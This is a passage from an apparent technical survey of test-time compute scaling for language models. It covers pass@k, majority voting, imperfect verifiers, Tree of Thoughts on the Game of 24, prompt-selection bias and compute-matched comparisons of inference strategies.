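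Differences in success rate between problems matter when extrapolating to more attempts. The chance that every attempt at a given problem fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average score over a benchmark can improve much more slowly. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) traces this slow growth to the many problems with success rates close to zero, using results from the Pythia models on 128 MATH problems. If a benchmark score is still rising after a thousand attempts, the gains may therefore come from a few very hard problems that the model has a small, constant chance of solving by luck on each attempt.

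### Majority voting

Pass@k assumes that someone can recognize a correct answer. Self-consistency doesn't need anyone to recognize it, but works only if the correct answer is common enough among the samples to win a vote.

In the simplest case there are two possible answers. With five votes, the correct answer wins if it gets at least three, which happens with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

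The numbers 10 and 5 count the ways to choose which votes are correct. The vote is right 68.3% of the time if p = 0.6 but only 31.7% of the time if p = 0.4, so voting lowers the model's accuracy when p = 0.4.

| Questions | 1 vote | 5 votes | 101 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with p = 0.6 | 60% | 68% | 98% |
| All with p = 0.4 | 40% | 32% | 2% |
| Half with p = 0.9, half with p = 0.45 | 67.5% | 70% | 58% |

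In the last row, a few votes fix most of the errors on the easy questions, while accuracy on the harder questions falls more slowly. Overall accuracy therefore rises at first, then falls toward 50%. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) shows that some mixtures of difficulty produce accuracy curves that change direction infinitely often. A benchmark score for self-consistency at one sample size therefore does not reliably predict its score at another.

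With more than two possible answers, the correct one wins if it gets more votes than any single wrong answer, even without a majority. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that with enough samples, the vote almost certainly picks a wrong answer whenever some wrong answer is more likely than the correct one. Voting accuracy can therefore stop improving even as more samples raise the chance that at least one is correct. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on MATH stayed near 43% with majority voting, although at least one sample was correct for 98% of the problems.

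Even when voting works, it also needs more samples than a perfect selector. Let Δ be the gap between the probability of the correct answer and that of the most likely wrong one. After n samples, the correct answer leads by about nΔ votes, while random variation in the lead grows with √n, so the lead becomes reliable once n is well above 1/Δ². A perfect selector needs only one correct sample, which takes on the order of 1/Δ attempts. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) proved both results in *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms*. By their bounds, with Δ = 0.1, 600 samples are enough for voting to be right 95% of the time, and 60 are enough for best-of-N with a perfect selector.

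The comparison favors best-of-N because it assumes a selector that always ranks the correct answer highest. Huang and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that the model's own probability for each answer would be such a selector when Δ is positive. But a user who sees only samples has to estimate those probabilities, which is what voting does. The result is better read as a measure of how much a good selector helps than as evidence that best-of-N is more efficient with whatever selector is available.

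### Checkers that make mistakes

Most selectors are imperfect. Chen and colleagues sampled 100 programs per problem from a fine-tuned Codex model, and at least one program passed the tests on 77.5% of the problems. When they instead chose the program with the highest average log-probability per token, the score was 44.5%, compared with 37.7% for a single sample, so most of the gain from sampling depended on having the tests.

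Now suppose p is 0.04 and a checker accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 40 are right, and the checker accepts 38 of them. It also accepts 96 of the 960 wrong answers. So only 38 of the 134 accepted answers, or 28%, are right.

More attempts don't change this percentage. Iyengar gives an exact formula for a system that picks at random among the accepted answers and fails if there are none. Let a be the chance that an answer is both right and accepted, and s the chance that it is accepted at all. After N attempts the success rate is

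(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Here a = 0.038 and s = 0.134. The success rate is 3.8% with one attempt, 22% with ten and 28% with a hundred, and more attempts don't raise it further. With an oracle checker, a hundred attempts would have reached 98.3%.

The ceiling depends mainly on how many wrong answers the checker accepts. Accepting every right answer would raise the ceiling only from 28% to 29%, while accepting 1% of wrong answers instead of 10% would raise it to 80%. The formula also applies to each problem separately. If the puzzles split into 49 with p near 8% and 51 with p = 0, the ceiling with the original checker would be about 22%, because every accepted answer to a puzzle with p = 0 is wrong.

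Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied this ceiling in programming in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, first released as *Inference Scaling fLaws*. They sampled at least 200 programs per task from each of several models on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. They used the original unit tests as the checker and a much larger set of tests from HumanEval+ to determine which programs were actually correct.

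Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. For several models, accepted programs were correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o. Those models couldn't have caught up by resampling against these tests, however many samples they drew. The result is specific to simple tasks with human-written tests, but the argument holds for any checker that accepts some wrong answers.

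Stroebl and colleagues also found that a program accepted on a later attempt is less likely to be correct. Their model divides tasks into easy and hard ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of the tasks were easy, with an 87% success rate per attempt, and the rest were hard, with a 13% success rate. The tests accepted every correct program and 25% of incorrect ones. Each row of the table is calculated from these rates, given that the tests rejected all earlier attempts.

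| Attempt | Chance that the task is hard | Right and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Wrong share of accepted programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 56% | 11% | 16% |
| 2 | 83% | 26% | 19% | 42% |
| 3 | 97% | 15% | 21% | 58% |

By the third attempt, an accepted program is more likely to be wrong than right. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, it is best to stop after two attempts, even when computation is free. In the experiments, when a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models tested. The usual benchmark score doesn't show this because it counts a wrong answer and no answer as equally bad.

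Iyengar's results on the same kind of data seem to show the opposite. The HumanEval tests accepted only 1.5% of wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o, probably because a strong model's errors are subtler. The two findings are compatible because they use different denominators. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 90%. With these acceptance rates, and no right programs rejected, 12% of the weak model's accepted programs would be wrong, but only 3% of the strong model's, because the strong model makes far fewer errors.

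Asking the checker repeatedly, as ToT does by collecting three verdicts per state, works only if the errors are reasonably independent. Iyengar studied eight language models that judged answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems. For a third of the wrong answers, at least six of the eight judges accepted the same answer. Taking a majority of nine judge calls instead of one barely changed the final success rate on MATH-500. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the judges' errors overlapped less, and nine calls raised the success rate by up to 4.8 percentage points.

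A checker can also do harm by rejecting good work. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks an AI agent to fix real software issues, Iyengar found that filtering a single attempt through a model-based checker, with no second attempt to fall back on, lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%.

The ceiling formula doesn't fit systems such as ToT, which rank states instead of accepting a random one above a threshold. Ranking can do better or worse, depending on how reliable the highest scores are. In Iyengar's data, choosing the answer with the highest combined score from many checkers gave 86% to 93% on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for judges. On GPQA it gave about 43%, worse than a single judge call.

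### A random-search baseline for the Game of 24

These formulas also show what a search could score with no reasoning at all. The Game of 24 has at most 3,888 possible sequences of operations. If s of them give 24, then 100 random sequences and an oracle checker solve the puzzle with probability

1 − (1 − s/3,888)^100

This is about 23% for s = 10 and 64% for s = 40. The earlier example of 4, 9, 10 and 13 has nine successful sequences. Four are versions of (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) that differ in the order of the steps or in the signs, and five calculate 4 × (9 + 10 − 13). Random search would solve it 21% of the time.

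GPT-4's best-of-100 score of 49% is less impressive next to these numbers. If every test puzzle had about 26 successful sequences, 100 random attempts would also solve about 49%. The single-attempt rates differ more, since GPT-4 solved 4% and random search would solve 0.7% (26 out of 3,888). GPT-4's successes were concentrated on about half the puzzles, so many of its hundred attempts were redundant. The real value of s varies between puzzles, so a proper baseline would count it for each of the hundred test puzzles, which ordinary code could do in seconds.

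Tree search can discard a bad start before finishing it. Suppose a solution takes three steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.34, so that a whole chain succeeds about 4% of the time. Sampling whole chains until one is correct takes about 25 attempts on average, or 75 steps. If a perfect checker approved each step before the next one began, the model would need about nine steps on average. This is the best theoretical argument for tree search, but it depends on how accurate the step checker is.

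The same perfect checker would help a random program too. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, seven of the 36 possible first steps leave numbers that can still make 24. Eight different random steps include at least one of those seven 86% of the time. If the program then keeps five states and tries eight different random steps from each, as in the ToT settings, it solves the puzzle about 59% of the time. This search proposes fewer than 90 steps, whereas a hundred random sequences use 300 steps and succeed 21% of the time.

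That program's success comes entirely from its checker, since knowing whether three numbers can make 24 is most of the puzzle. The 59% would not measure the ability of whatever proposed the steps. In the original ToT experiment, GPT-4 was also the evaluator and made mistakes, so this baseline doesn't explain the 74%. But it does show why a tree search with an exact step checker needs a random proposer as a control.

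Real search also doesn't generate attempts the way the formulas assume. In ToT, the model writes the steps in a list together, so they aren't independent draws. Eight random first steps would include a good one 86% of the time without repeats, but 82% with repeats allowed. Branches of a tree also share their early steps, so an error in the first layer can ruin all of them. It would therefore be a mistake to count 88 scored states as 88 separate attempts in the pass@k formula.

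### Choosing the best prompt on the test set

The search described so far chooses among answers to one problem. Researchers also choose among prompts and search settings, and if they use the test questions to do so, the winning score is too high for a different reason.

Suppose 20 prompts each have a true accuracy of 50%, and a researcher tries them all on the same 100 questions. Each score has a standard error of five points. The highest of 20 independent, normally distributed scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the top prompt should score about 59%. On new questions it would fall back to 50%. A best-of-N score with an oracle checker wouldn't fall like this, because it measures the accuracy of a system that anyone with the same checker could run again. If an oracle could choose among the 20 prompts separately for each question, and their errors were independent,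 the score would be almost 100%.

This bias doesn't require any training. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that it arises whenever researchers use the same labeled data to pick a prompt and to report its performance.

In practice the prompts' errors are correlated, because a hard question tends to defeat all of them. The shared part of the error moves every score up or down together and gives no prompt an advantage. If each pair of scores has correlation ρ, the expected excess is

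1.87 × 5 × √(1 − ρ) percentage points

The excess falls from 9.3 points at ρ = 0 to 6.6 at ρ = 0.5 and 4.2 at ρ = 0.8. A larger test also reduces the excess, to about 3 points with 1,000 questions and no correlation.

Some prompts are truly better than others, so part of the winner's lead is usually real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for separating the real part from luck. If real differences account for half of the variance in measured scores, on average half of the winner's lead over the mean is real and half is luck.

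Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, applied this reasoning to the usual comparison with random guessing. They argued that someone who reports the best of t prompts should compare it with the best of t random guessers. On 100 yes-or-no questions, the best of ten guessers scores 57.5% on average, compared with 50% for a single guesser. They tested six language models on 16 small multiple-choice tasks and picked the best of up to 200 prompts each time. The models had about 7 billion parameters each and were compressed to make the setting harder. In 255 of 288 experiments the best prompt beat the ordinary baseline, but in 56 of those 255 (22%) it didn't beat the stronger one.

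The stronger baseline treats the guessers as independent. Prompts for the same model are likely to be correlated, so this baseline may be too strict in some cases. But it gave fewer false alarms than the ordinary baseline when Yauney and Mimno used it to predict whether a prompt would beat chance on held-out questions. The choice of baseline matters less when models do well and researchers try only a few prompts. In two sets of published results with ten prompts per task, 3% and 6% of the scores above the ordinary baseline failed to beat the stronger one. In a third set, with 320 prompt formats per task, about 10% did.

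Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, measured the problem in automated prompt tuning, using eleven open-weight models and the math and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark. The best tuned prompt's score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference, depending on the subject and tuning method. In 67 of 176 comparisons, the two scores also led to different conclusions about whether tuning had beaten the default prompt. Their reference is close to an average over the shortlisted prompts, so these gaps include some real differences in quality as well as luck. They are still much smaller than the nine points in the independent example.

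Choosing a prompt without extra labeled data is hard. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, studied claims that a model could learn a task from a handful of examples. Researchers had often tuned the prompt on many more examples before making such claims. Perez and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-3, on tasks that asked for facts such as a person's birthplace. They gave the models five examples per task and used the same five to choose among about a dozen prompts.

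The chosen prompts scored 5 to 7 points below the best ones and closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best. For most model sizes, they beat an average prompt only about 56% of the time. Perez and colleagues seem to have identified the best prompts with the same test examples used to score them, so luck probably accounts for some of the gap. This doesn't affect the low success rate against an average prompt, which shows how much information a well-tuned prompt can carry from the examples used to tune it.

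Tree search has many settings to tune, including the wording of several prompts, the number of candidates, the breadth and the weight given to each verdict. If a researcher tried 20 versions on the same hundred puzzles, each with a true score of 74% and independent errors, the best would score about 8 points too high. That is too little to explain the 70-point gap between ToT and a single chain of thought, but it could easily produce a small lead over a rival method. Fricke and colleagues avoided this bias by tuning their ToT settings on puzzles outside the test set.

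## Experiments that give every method the same budget

On the Game of 24, a hundred chains of thought with a checker closed most of the gap between a single chain and ToT, but ToT cost 57% more than the hundred chains, so its remaining lead may come from the extra spending. A compute-matched comparison rules this out by giving every method the same inference compute. Several groups have run such comparisons since 2024. Simple methods have usually done at least as well as elaborate ones, with some exceptions, and the result can depend on how the researchers counted the compute.

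### What to count

A budget can limit the number of calls, output tokens, total tokens, money or elapsed time. Calls are easy to plan, but one call may produce ten tokens and another ten thousand. Counting only output tokens leaves out the input, while counting total tokens gives input and output equal weight. A spending limit weights them by their prices. Elapsed time depends on how many calls can run at once.

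Suppose two methods solve the same share of problems, so the cheaper one is better. Method A samples 20 200-token answers from a single 1,000-token prompt. Method B makes eight calls one after another, each with a new 2,000-token prompt and a 300-token response. Input costs $10 per million tokens, and output costs $30 per million.

| Measure | Method A | Method B | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 20 | 8 | B |
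| Output tokens | 4,000 | 2,400 | B |
| Total tokens, input counted every time | 24,000 | 18,400 | B |
| Total tokens, repeated input counted once | 5,000 | 18,400 | A |
| Money, input charged every time | $0.32 | $0.23 | B |
| Money, repeated input charged once | $0.13 | $0.23 | A |
| Longest run of tokens written in sequence | 200 | 2,400 | A |

Method B looks better than method A if the server processes A's prompt separately for each of the 20 samples, but not if it processes the prompt once and reuses it. A real tree search falls between these two cases because its prompts share instructions and worked examples but contain different states.

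Reuse matters even more for agents that reread their whole history at every step. If each step adds 500 tokens, an agent reads 22,500 tokens of history over ten steps, although only 4,500 of them are distinct.

The choice of budget measure has also changed rankings in practice. In *Reasoning in Token Economies*, Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024) built a strategy that requested four responses in each query. On MATH with GPT-3.5, it seemed to beat self-consistency when both used the same number of queries, but it never did when both used the same total number of tokens. For this reason, they recommend total tokens as the main measure.

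Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Agents That Matter* that the right way to measure a budget depends on the purpose. Dollars matter to a company choosing a product, but a researcher comparing models should avoid them because prices fall over time and some developers can charge less because of their size.

Measuring the budget in elapsed time again changes which methods do best. A majority vote has to wait for its slowest chain. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested a rule that stops generation once the first few chains finish and takes a vote among those. On math benchmarks, waiting for the first three gave a better trade-off than waiting for every chain.

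### Self-consistency against costlier strategies

Wang and colleagues ran the broadest of the early comparisons. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three open-weight models on 100 questions from each of five datasets, and capped every method at 20 queries or 10,000 tokens per question. The datasets were GSM8K, MATH, TheoremQA (college-level questions), CommonsenseQA (everyday questions) and HotpotQA (questions that require facts from several documents).

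Apart from ToT, which they tested only on the Game of 24, self-consistency had five rivals:

- In multi-agent debate, six copies of the model answer, then read one another's answers and respond in two more rounds. That makes 18 queries.
- In Reflexion, the model answers, criticizes its answer and tries again, with up to ten answers and nine critiques.
- Plan and Solve asks for a plan before the solution.
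- Least to Most splits the question into smaller ones.
- Progressive Hints feeds earlier answers back to the model as hints.

Self-consistency generally beat debate and Reflexion at the same budget, except on HotpotQA, where it remained competitive. It also matched or beat the other three strategies in most cases, even though Wang and colleagues added voting to those too. Plan and Solve with voting did better on HotpotQA, and other prompting styles scored higher for some other combinations of model and dataset. With only 100 questions per dataset, small gaps are weak evidence, but the overall pattern is more reliable because it recurred across models.

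The first round of debate is the same as drawing six independent samples, so the two methods had identical scores up to the sixth query. After that, debate improved more slowly than independent sampling. The agents' answers became more alike with each round, which left less variety among the votes, and each round used more compute because every agent had to read the earlier discussion.

A comparison at equal budgets is still unfair if only one method has an oracle checker. On MATH, GPT-4 with Reflexion clearly beat self-consistency when an oracle stopped it at a correct answer. When stopping depended on GPT-4's own evaluation instead, Reflexion did worse than voting among its attempts and only slightly better than stopping at random.

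### The exception on the Game of 24

Tree of Thoughts did much better than the other elaborate strategies. Wang and colleagues ran it on the same 100 puzzles as the original study and scored it in two ways. One counted only the answer the method ranked first, and the other counted a puzzle as solved if any final answer was correct, which requires an oracle checker.

| Method | Proposer | Evaluator | First-ranked answer correct | Any answer correct |
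|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 chains of thought | GPT-4 | none | 17% | 56% |
| ToT, breadth 1 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 65% | 65% |
| ToT, breadth 3 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 77% | 77% |
| ToT, breadth 5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% |
| ToT, breadth 5 | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 68% | 72% |
| ToT, breadth 5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 30% | 38% |
| ToT, breadth 5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 25% | 35% |
| ToT, breadth 5 | GPT-4 | random | 0% | 4% |
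| 100 chains of thought | GPT-3.5 | none | 4% | 46% |

With GPT-4, the tree scored 57 points higher than a hundred chains on the first-ranked answer and 20 points higher when both methods had a checker. The 20-point lead is the better estimate of what the tree added, because voting works very poorly on this puzzle.

If repeated prompts are not discounted, the 20-point lead was probably measured at nearly equal cost. The search cost $159.87 for 100 puzzles, or $1.60 each, which is close to the earlier undiscounted estimates for both methods. With the discount, a fair test would give the chains more samples.

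Wang and colleagues concluded that ToT falls well behind self-consistency with GPT-3.5, and that weaker models should use the simpler method. Their table supports this only when a checker can pick out a correct answer from the candidates. In that case, a hundred chains solved 46% of the puzzles and the tree solved 35%. When only the first-ranked answer counted, the tree solved 25% and self-consistency solved 4%. Sampling was the better choice for GPT-3.5 on this puzzle because its answers are easy to check, not because voting selected the right ones.

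The original 74% may have counted up to five final answers per puzzle. In this table, the tree scored 74% on its first-ranked answer and 76% on the best of all its final answers, so the choice of which to count makes little difference to its score with GPT-4.

Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 as the evaluator, while GPT-4 still proposed the steps, cut the cost of the search from $159.87 to $33.53 and lowered the score from 76% to 72%. Evaluation therefore accounted for at least 79% of the original cost. The search solved four more of the 100 puzzles with the stronger evaluator, at nearly $32 per additional puzzle, but a difference that small could easily be chance. Asking GPT-4 for one verdict per state instead of three lowered the score by only one point.

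A weak proposer lowered the score far more, to 38% even with GPT-4 as the evaluator. The original study found the same asymmetry. The search still needed some evaluation to make use of GPT-4's proposals, because it solved only 4% when it kept states at random. GPT-3.5 was nearly good enough for that evaluation.

### How well GPT-4 recognized its own errors

The rough verdicts that are accurate enough to rank arithmetic states may not be accurate enough to check finished answers. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 judge its own answers on the five datasets. The last two columns below, calculated from their acceptance rates, show the share of all answers that were correct and the share of accepted answers that were correct.

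| Dataset | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Correct before filtering | Correct after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 99% | 16% | 93% | 94% |
| MATH | 91% | 46% | 55% | 67% |
| TheoremQA | 95% | 23% | 44% | 49% |
| HotpotQA | 99% | 3% | 67% | 67% |
| CommonsenseQA | 99% | 6% | 91% | 91% |

GPT-4 accepted nearly all of its own answers. On HotpotQA it caught only 3% of the wrong ones, so filtering left accuracy practically unchanged. The overall accuracy of the verdicts can hide this problem. On CommonsenseQA the verdicts were right 90% of the time, but accepting every answer would have been right 91% of the time, because 91% of the answers were correct.

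The filter helped a lot only on MATH, where the wording of the question to the evaluator mattered. Asking a yes-or-no question caught 46% of the wrong answers, compared with 15% when asking for a score from 1 to 10 and 12% when asking for a probability. In a small test, letting GPT-4 reason before giving its verdict raised its overall accuracy by less than one point.

Weighting each vote by GPT-4's confidence in the answer improved on plain self-consistency for GSM8K and MATH but not for the other three datasets. Even those gains depended on reusing stored input. GPT-4 judges each answer in a single word, but it has to read the question and the whole answer again to do so. This adds almost nothing to the budget used if the server stores that text, but a considerable amount if it doesn't.

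### Simple retries against a tree-search agent

Programming problems often come with example tests, so a very simple program can keep sampling solutions until one passes. Kapoor and colleagues compared this approach with several published agents on HumanEval's 164 Python problems. The agents included Language Agent Tree Search (LATS), which explores alternative programs in a tree, and LDB, which debugs a program by following its execution step by step.

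The baselines made at most five attempts. The "retry" baseline kept the temperature at zero, where GPT-4's output still varied slightly. The "warming" baseline raised it from 0 to 0.3 and then 0.5. The table shows averages over five runs with the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo.

| Method | Problems solved | Cost of the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| One call | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Retry | 92.0% | $2.51 |
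| Warming | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Reflexion | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LDB | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LATS | 88.0% | $134.50 |

Tree search (LATS) cost 55 times as much as warming and solved fewer problems. It also solved slightly fewer than a single call, although the ranges across the five runs overlapped. LATS also did worse than warming with the June 2023 version of GPT-4, solving 83.5% for $360.02 compared with 90.6% for $3.88. It helped GPT-3.5, raising its score from 73.9% to 80.4% for $9.49, but a program that started with a cheap model and moved to more expensive ones whenever the tests failed reached 85.0% for $0.27.

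The result is strong evidence against paying for LATS on HumanEval, but weaker evidence about tree search in general. GPT-4 solved about nine in ten problems in one call, so no method could improve the score much. LATS also had the model write some of its own tests, while the retry programs used the tests supplied with each problem. Part of the gap may therefore come from the quality of the tests. Kapoor and colleagues left open whether planning and reflection would help on harder software tasks.

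*HarnessTax*, a later study of coding agents described in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), found that changing the program around the model affected cost far more than success. Its best pairing of model and program succeeded in 97.8% of attempts on a sample of real software issues, which again left little room for improvement. Another study described in the same paper tested four open-weight models and found that planning made the weaker ones more accurate but mainly lowered cost for the stronger ones.

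Repeated sampling is less clearly worthwhile for agents that use tools, because each new sample repeats all the searches and rereads the results. Simhadri (2026) measured this tradeoff with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?* On HotpotQA, one agent run solved 38.3% of questions using about 9,200 tokens per question, while a vote among three runs solved 44.4% using 27,800. On FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark, tripling the tokens raised accuracy only from 62.2% to 63.3%.

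On GSM8K, where the tools hardly matter, revising a finished answer once raised accuracy from 75.7% to 85.9% with 28% more tokens, while voting among three runs reached only 79.2% with three times as many tokens. Repeated sampling is therefore not always the strongest low-compute baseline. Reflexion had the highest scores on the two tool-heavy benchmarks, 46.0% and 78.4%, but Simhadri's program stopped its retries as soon as the answer matched the reference, so those scores rely on an oracle checker that a user wouldn't have.

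### When beam search beats best-of-N

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared best-of-N with beam search using the same selector for both, whereas the comparisons described so far changed the selector along with the search. The selector was a model trained to estimate, after each step of a solution, how likely the solution was to end correctly. Best-of-N used it to choose among finished answers, and beam search used it to choose which partial solutions to continue. Both methods sampled from PaLM 2-S*, a Google model, on 500 MATH problems.

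Beam search is a form of breadth-first search. With a budget of N and a width of M, each round keeps the N/M partial solutions with the highest scores and samples M continuations of each, so there are always N candidates. With N = 16 and M = 4, four of the 16 partial solutions survive each round. Snell and colleagues counted this search as 16 generations, the same as 16 full samples. They did not include the computation used by the scoring model, which beam search relies on at every step to choose which partial solutions to keep.

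Beam search clearly beat best-of-N at small budgets. Its lead disappeared as the budget grew toward the maximum of 256 generations, and it often fell below best-of-N. Looking a few steps ahead before scoring each step generally did worse than the other methods at the same budget, partly because the extra steps used much of that budget, even though it should have made the scores more accurate.

Difficulty explained much of the pattern. Snell and colleagues divided the problems into five levels by how often the model solved them.

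- On the two easiest levels, beam search got worse as its budget grew.
- On the next two, it consistently beat best-of-N.
- On the hardest level, neither method made much progress.

The decline on easy problems looks like a failure of the scoring model. A stronger search finds more of the solutions that the scoring model rates highly, including those it rates highly by mistake. Some of the solutions the search found ended in repetitive, uninformative steps, and others were only one or two steps long. Best-of-N optimizes the score less aggressively, so scoring mistakes affect it less. On harder problems, the language model rarely produces a correct solution by itself, and guidance during the search helps more than the scoring errors hurt.

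With the best search settings for each difficulty level, 16 generations nearly matched best-of-N with 64. This fourfold reduction doesn't count the 2,048 samples per problem used to estimate difficulty, which is eight times the largest search budget. Snell and colleagues acknowledged the omission and suggested that a practical system could reuse some of that computation for its search.

They also compared extra search with a larger model, keeping total compute across training and use the same. On problems that the smaller model sometimes solved, search could make it outperform a model about 14 times its size. On the hardest problems, the larger model was usually the better use of compute.

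These results come from a model that didn't reason at length, and later tests have been less favorable to beam search. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy fell sharply for the reasoning models DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B once the beam size exceeded two. For two other reasoning models, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B, accuracy stayed flat or fell as the beam grew. A wider beam uses more tokens, so the extra compute either didn't improve accuracy or reduced it.

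Adding variety can improve beam search. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) describes a version that divides the budget among independent subtrees, so that the whole search can't end up following one highly scored early step. This version beats ordinary beam search on easy and medium problems at large budgets, the same conditions in which Snell and colleagues saw the most over-optimization.

*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives what it describes as the first performance guarantee for this kind of search. It also cites an earlier proof that sampling more answers doesn't always improve best-of-N.

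### One call against five multi-call designs

By 2026, models that reason at length before answering had made it possible to use a single call with the entire token budget as a different baseline. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared this baseline with five systems that split the budget among several calls. The models tested were Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. The questions came from FRAMES and MuSiQue, two benchmarks that require combining several facts. All the MuSiQue questions needed four steps.

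The budget covered only thinking tokens, the text a model writes while reasoning, not prompts or final answers. The sequential design passes results from one step of a plan to the next. The subtask design solves parts of the question in parallel. A third design assigns roles such as solver and skeptic. The debate design produces two answers and two critiques, and in the ensemble design a judge chooses among independent answers. The table shows average accuracy across the four models and two benchmarks.

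| Thinking-token limit | One call | Sequential | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 34.2% | 36.5% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 38.3% | 39.8% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 39.6% | 41.7% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
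| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

A single call had the highest average score at every token limit except the lowest. It led by three points at 1,000 tokens, but roles, debate and the ensemble scored almost as high at 10,000.

The limits were only upper bounds, however. On FRAMES with a limit of 10,000, one call to Qwen3 used 1,307 thinking tokens on average and solved 26.3%. The ensemble used 5,571 and also solved 26.3%. The designs that caught up therefore often used several times as many tokens, and if every method had used the same number, one call would look better than it does in the bottom row. The budget also excludes the tokens that later calls use to read earlier results, which again favors the multi-call designs.

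The exception at 100 tokens is probably largely a measurement fault. The Gemini models can exceed their thinking limit. With a limit of 100 on FRAMES, one call to Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36.8% with 84 reported thinking tokens, the sequential design scored 65.4% with 281, and debate scored 64.9% with 317. The two open-weight models stayed within the limit, and for them debate's average lead over one call was about 2 points, compared with 8 points across all four models. None of the systems could reason usefully at 100 tokens.

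Outside researchers also can't verify how much computation a method used from Gemini's token counts. In one Gemini 2.5 Flash call on MuSiQue, with a limit of 10,000 thinking tokens, the reported count was 1,687, but the visible reasoning came to only about 359. The count could still be right, since the interface may show only part of the reasoning. Tran and Kiela matched the requested limits because they had no reliable measure of actual use.

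A single call did not always score highest. On MuSiQue, with Gemini 2.5 Pro limited to 5,000 thinking tokens, debate solved 47.0% of the questions and a single call solved 41.9%. When the prompt asked the single call to consider several interpretations before answering, it solved 45.5%, which was statistically indistinguishable from debate. With no limit on thinking, Gemini 3 Pro Preview solved 49.1% with one call and 48.9% with the sequential design. None of the five designs was a tree search that could return to an earlier state, so the evidence about ToT is indirect.

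Tran and Kiela also offer a theoretical reason to expect one call to win. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single call can see, including its earlier reasoning, and M the messages that a multi-call system produces from C. The data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, says that processing can't add information about Y:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The best possible reader of C makes no more errors than the best possible reader of M, because a reader of C could produce the messages itself and then do whatever the reader of M does.

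That step is also the weakness of the argument, because it ignores the computation needed to produce the messages, and the proof never accounts for the token budget. The best possible reader has unlimited computation, whereas the experiment tests what a model can do with limited computation. In the Game of 24, the four numbers already contain all the information about the solution, and the whole difficulty is working it out.

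Taken literally, the same argument would make chain of thought pointless, because a model's reasoning is derived from the question and gives an ideal reader no new information about the answer. But in Tran and Kiela's own results, raising the token limit from 100 to 1,000 improved a single call from 29.0% to 41.8%. The inequality implies that a summary passed between calls can lose information, but it doesn't establish which system makes better use of a thousand tokens.

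Because real models use their context imperfectly, Tran and Kiela tested the effect of corrupting it by replacing some of the tokens in Qwen3's reasoning with random ones. With 30% of the tokens replaced, a single call scored 24.3% and the sequential design scored 21.7%. With 70% replaced, the single call scored 20.0% and the sequential design scored 22.5%. Adding irrelevant sentences didn't put the sequential design ahead. Splitting a problem into several calls may therefore help when a single line of reasoning is badly corrupted, but in this test that took much more corruption than ordinary use is likely to cause.

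### One long response or many short ones

The same budget can also allow one long chain or several shorter ones. Snell and colleagues studied an early version of this choice by training a model to revise its own answers. Revising one answer repeatedly did slightly better than sampling the same number of answers independently. Easy questions benefited most from revision alone, and harder ones from a mixture of revisions and fresh attempts. But revision turned about 38% of correct answers into wrong ones, so the program still needed a selector to choose among the versions.

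Initially, tests on reasoning models favored one long chain. *L1* (2025), which trained small models to control the length of their reasoning, found that a majority vote over shorter chains was almost always worse than a longer chain with the same total tokens. Voting still improved the models, in some cases by more than 10%.

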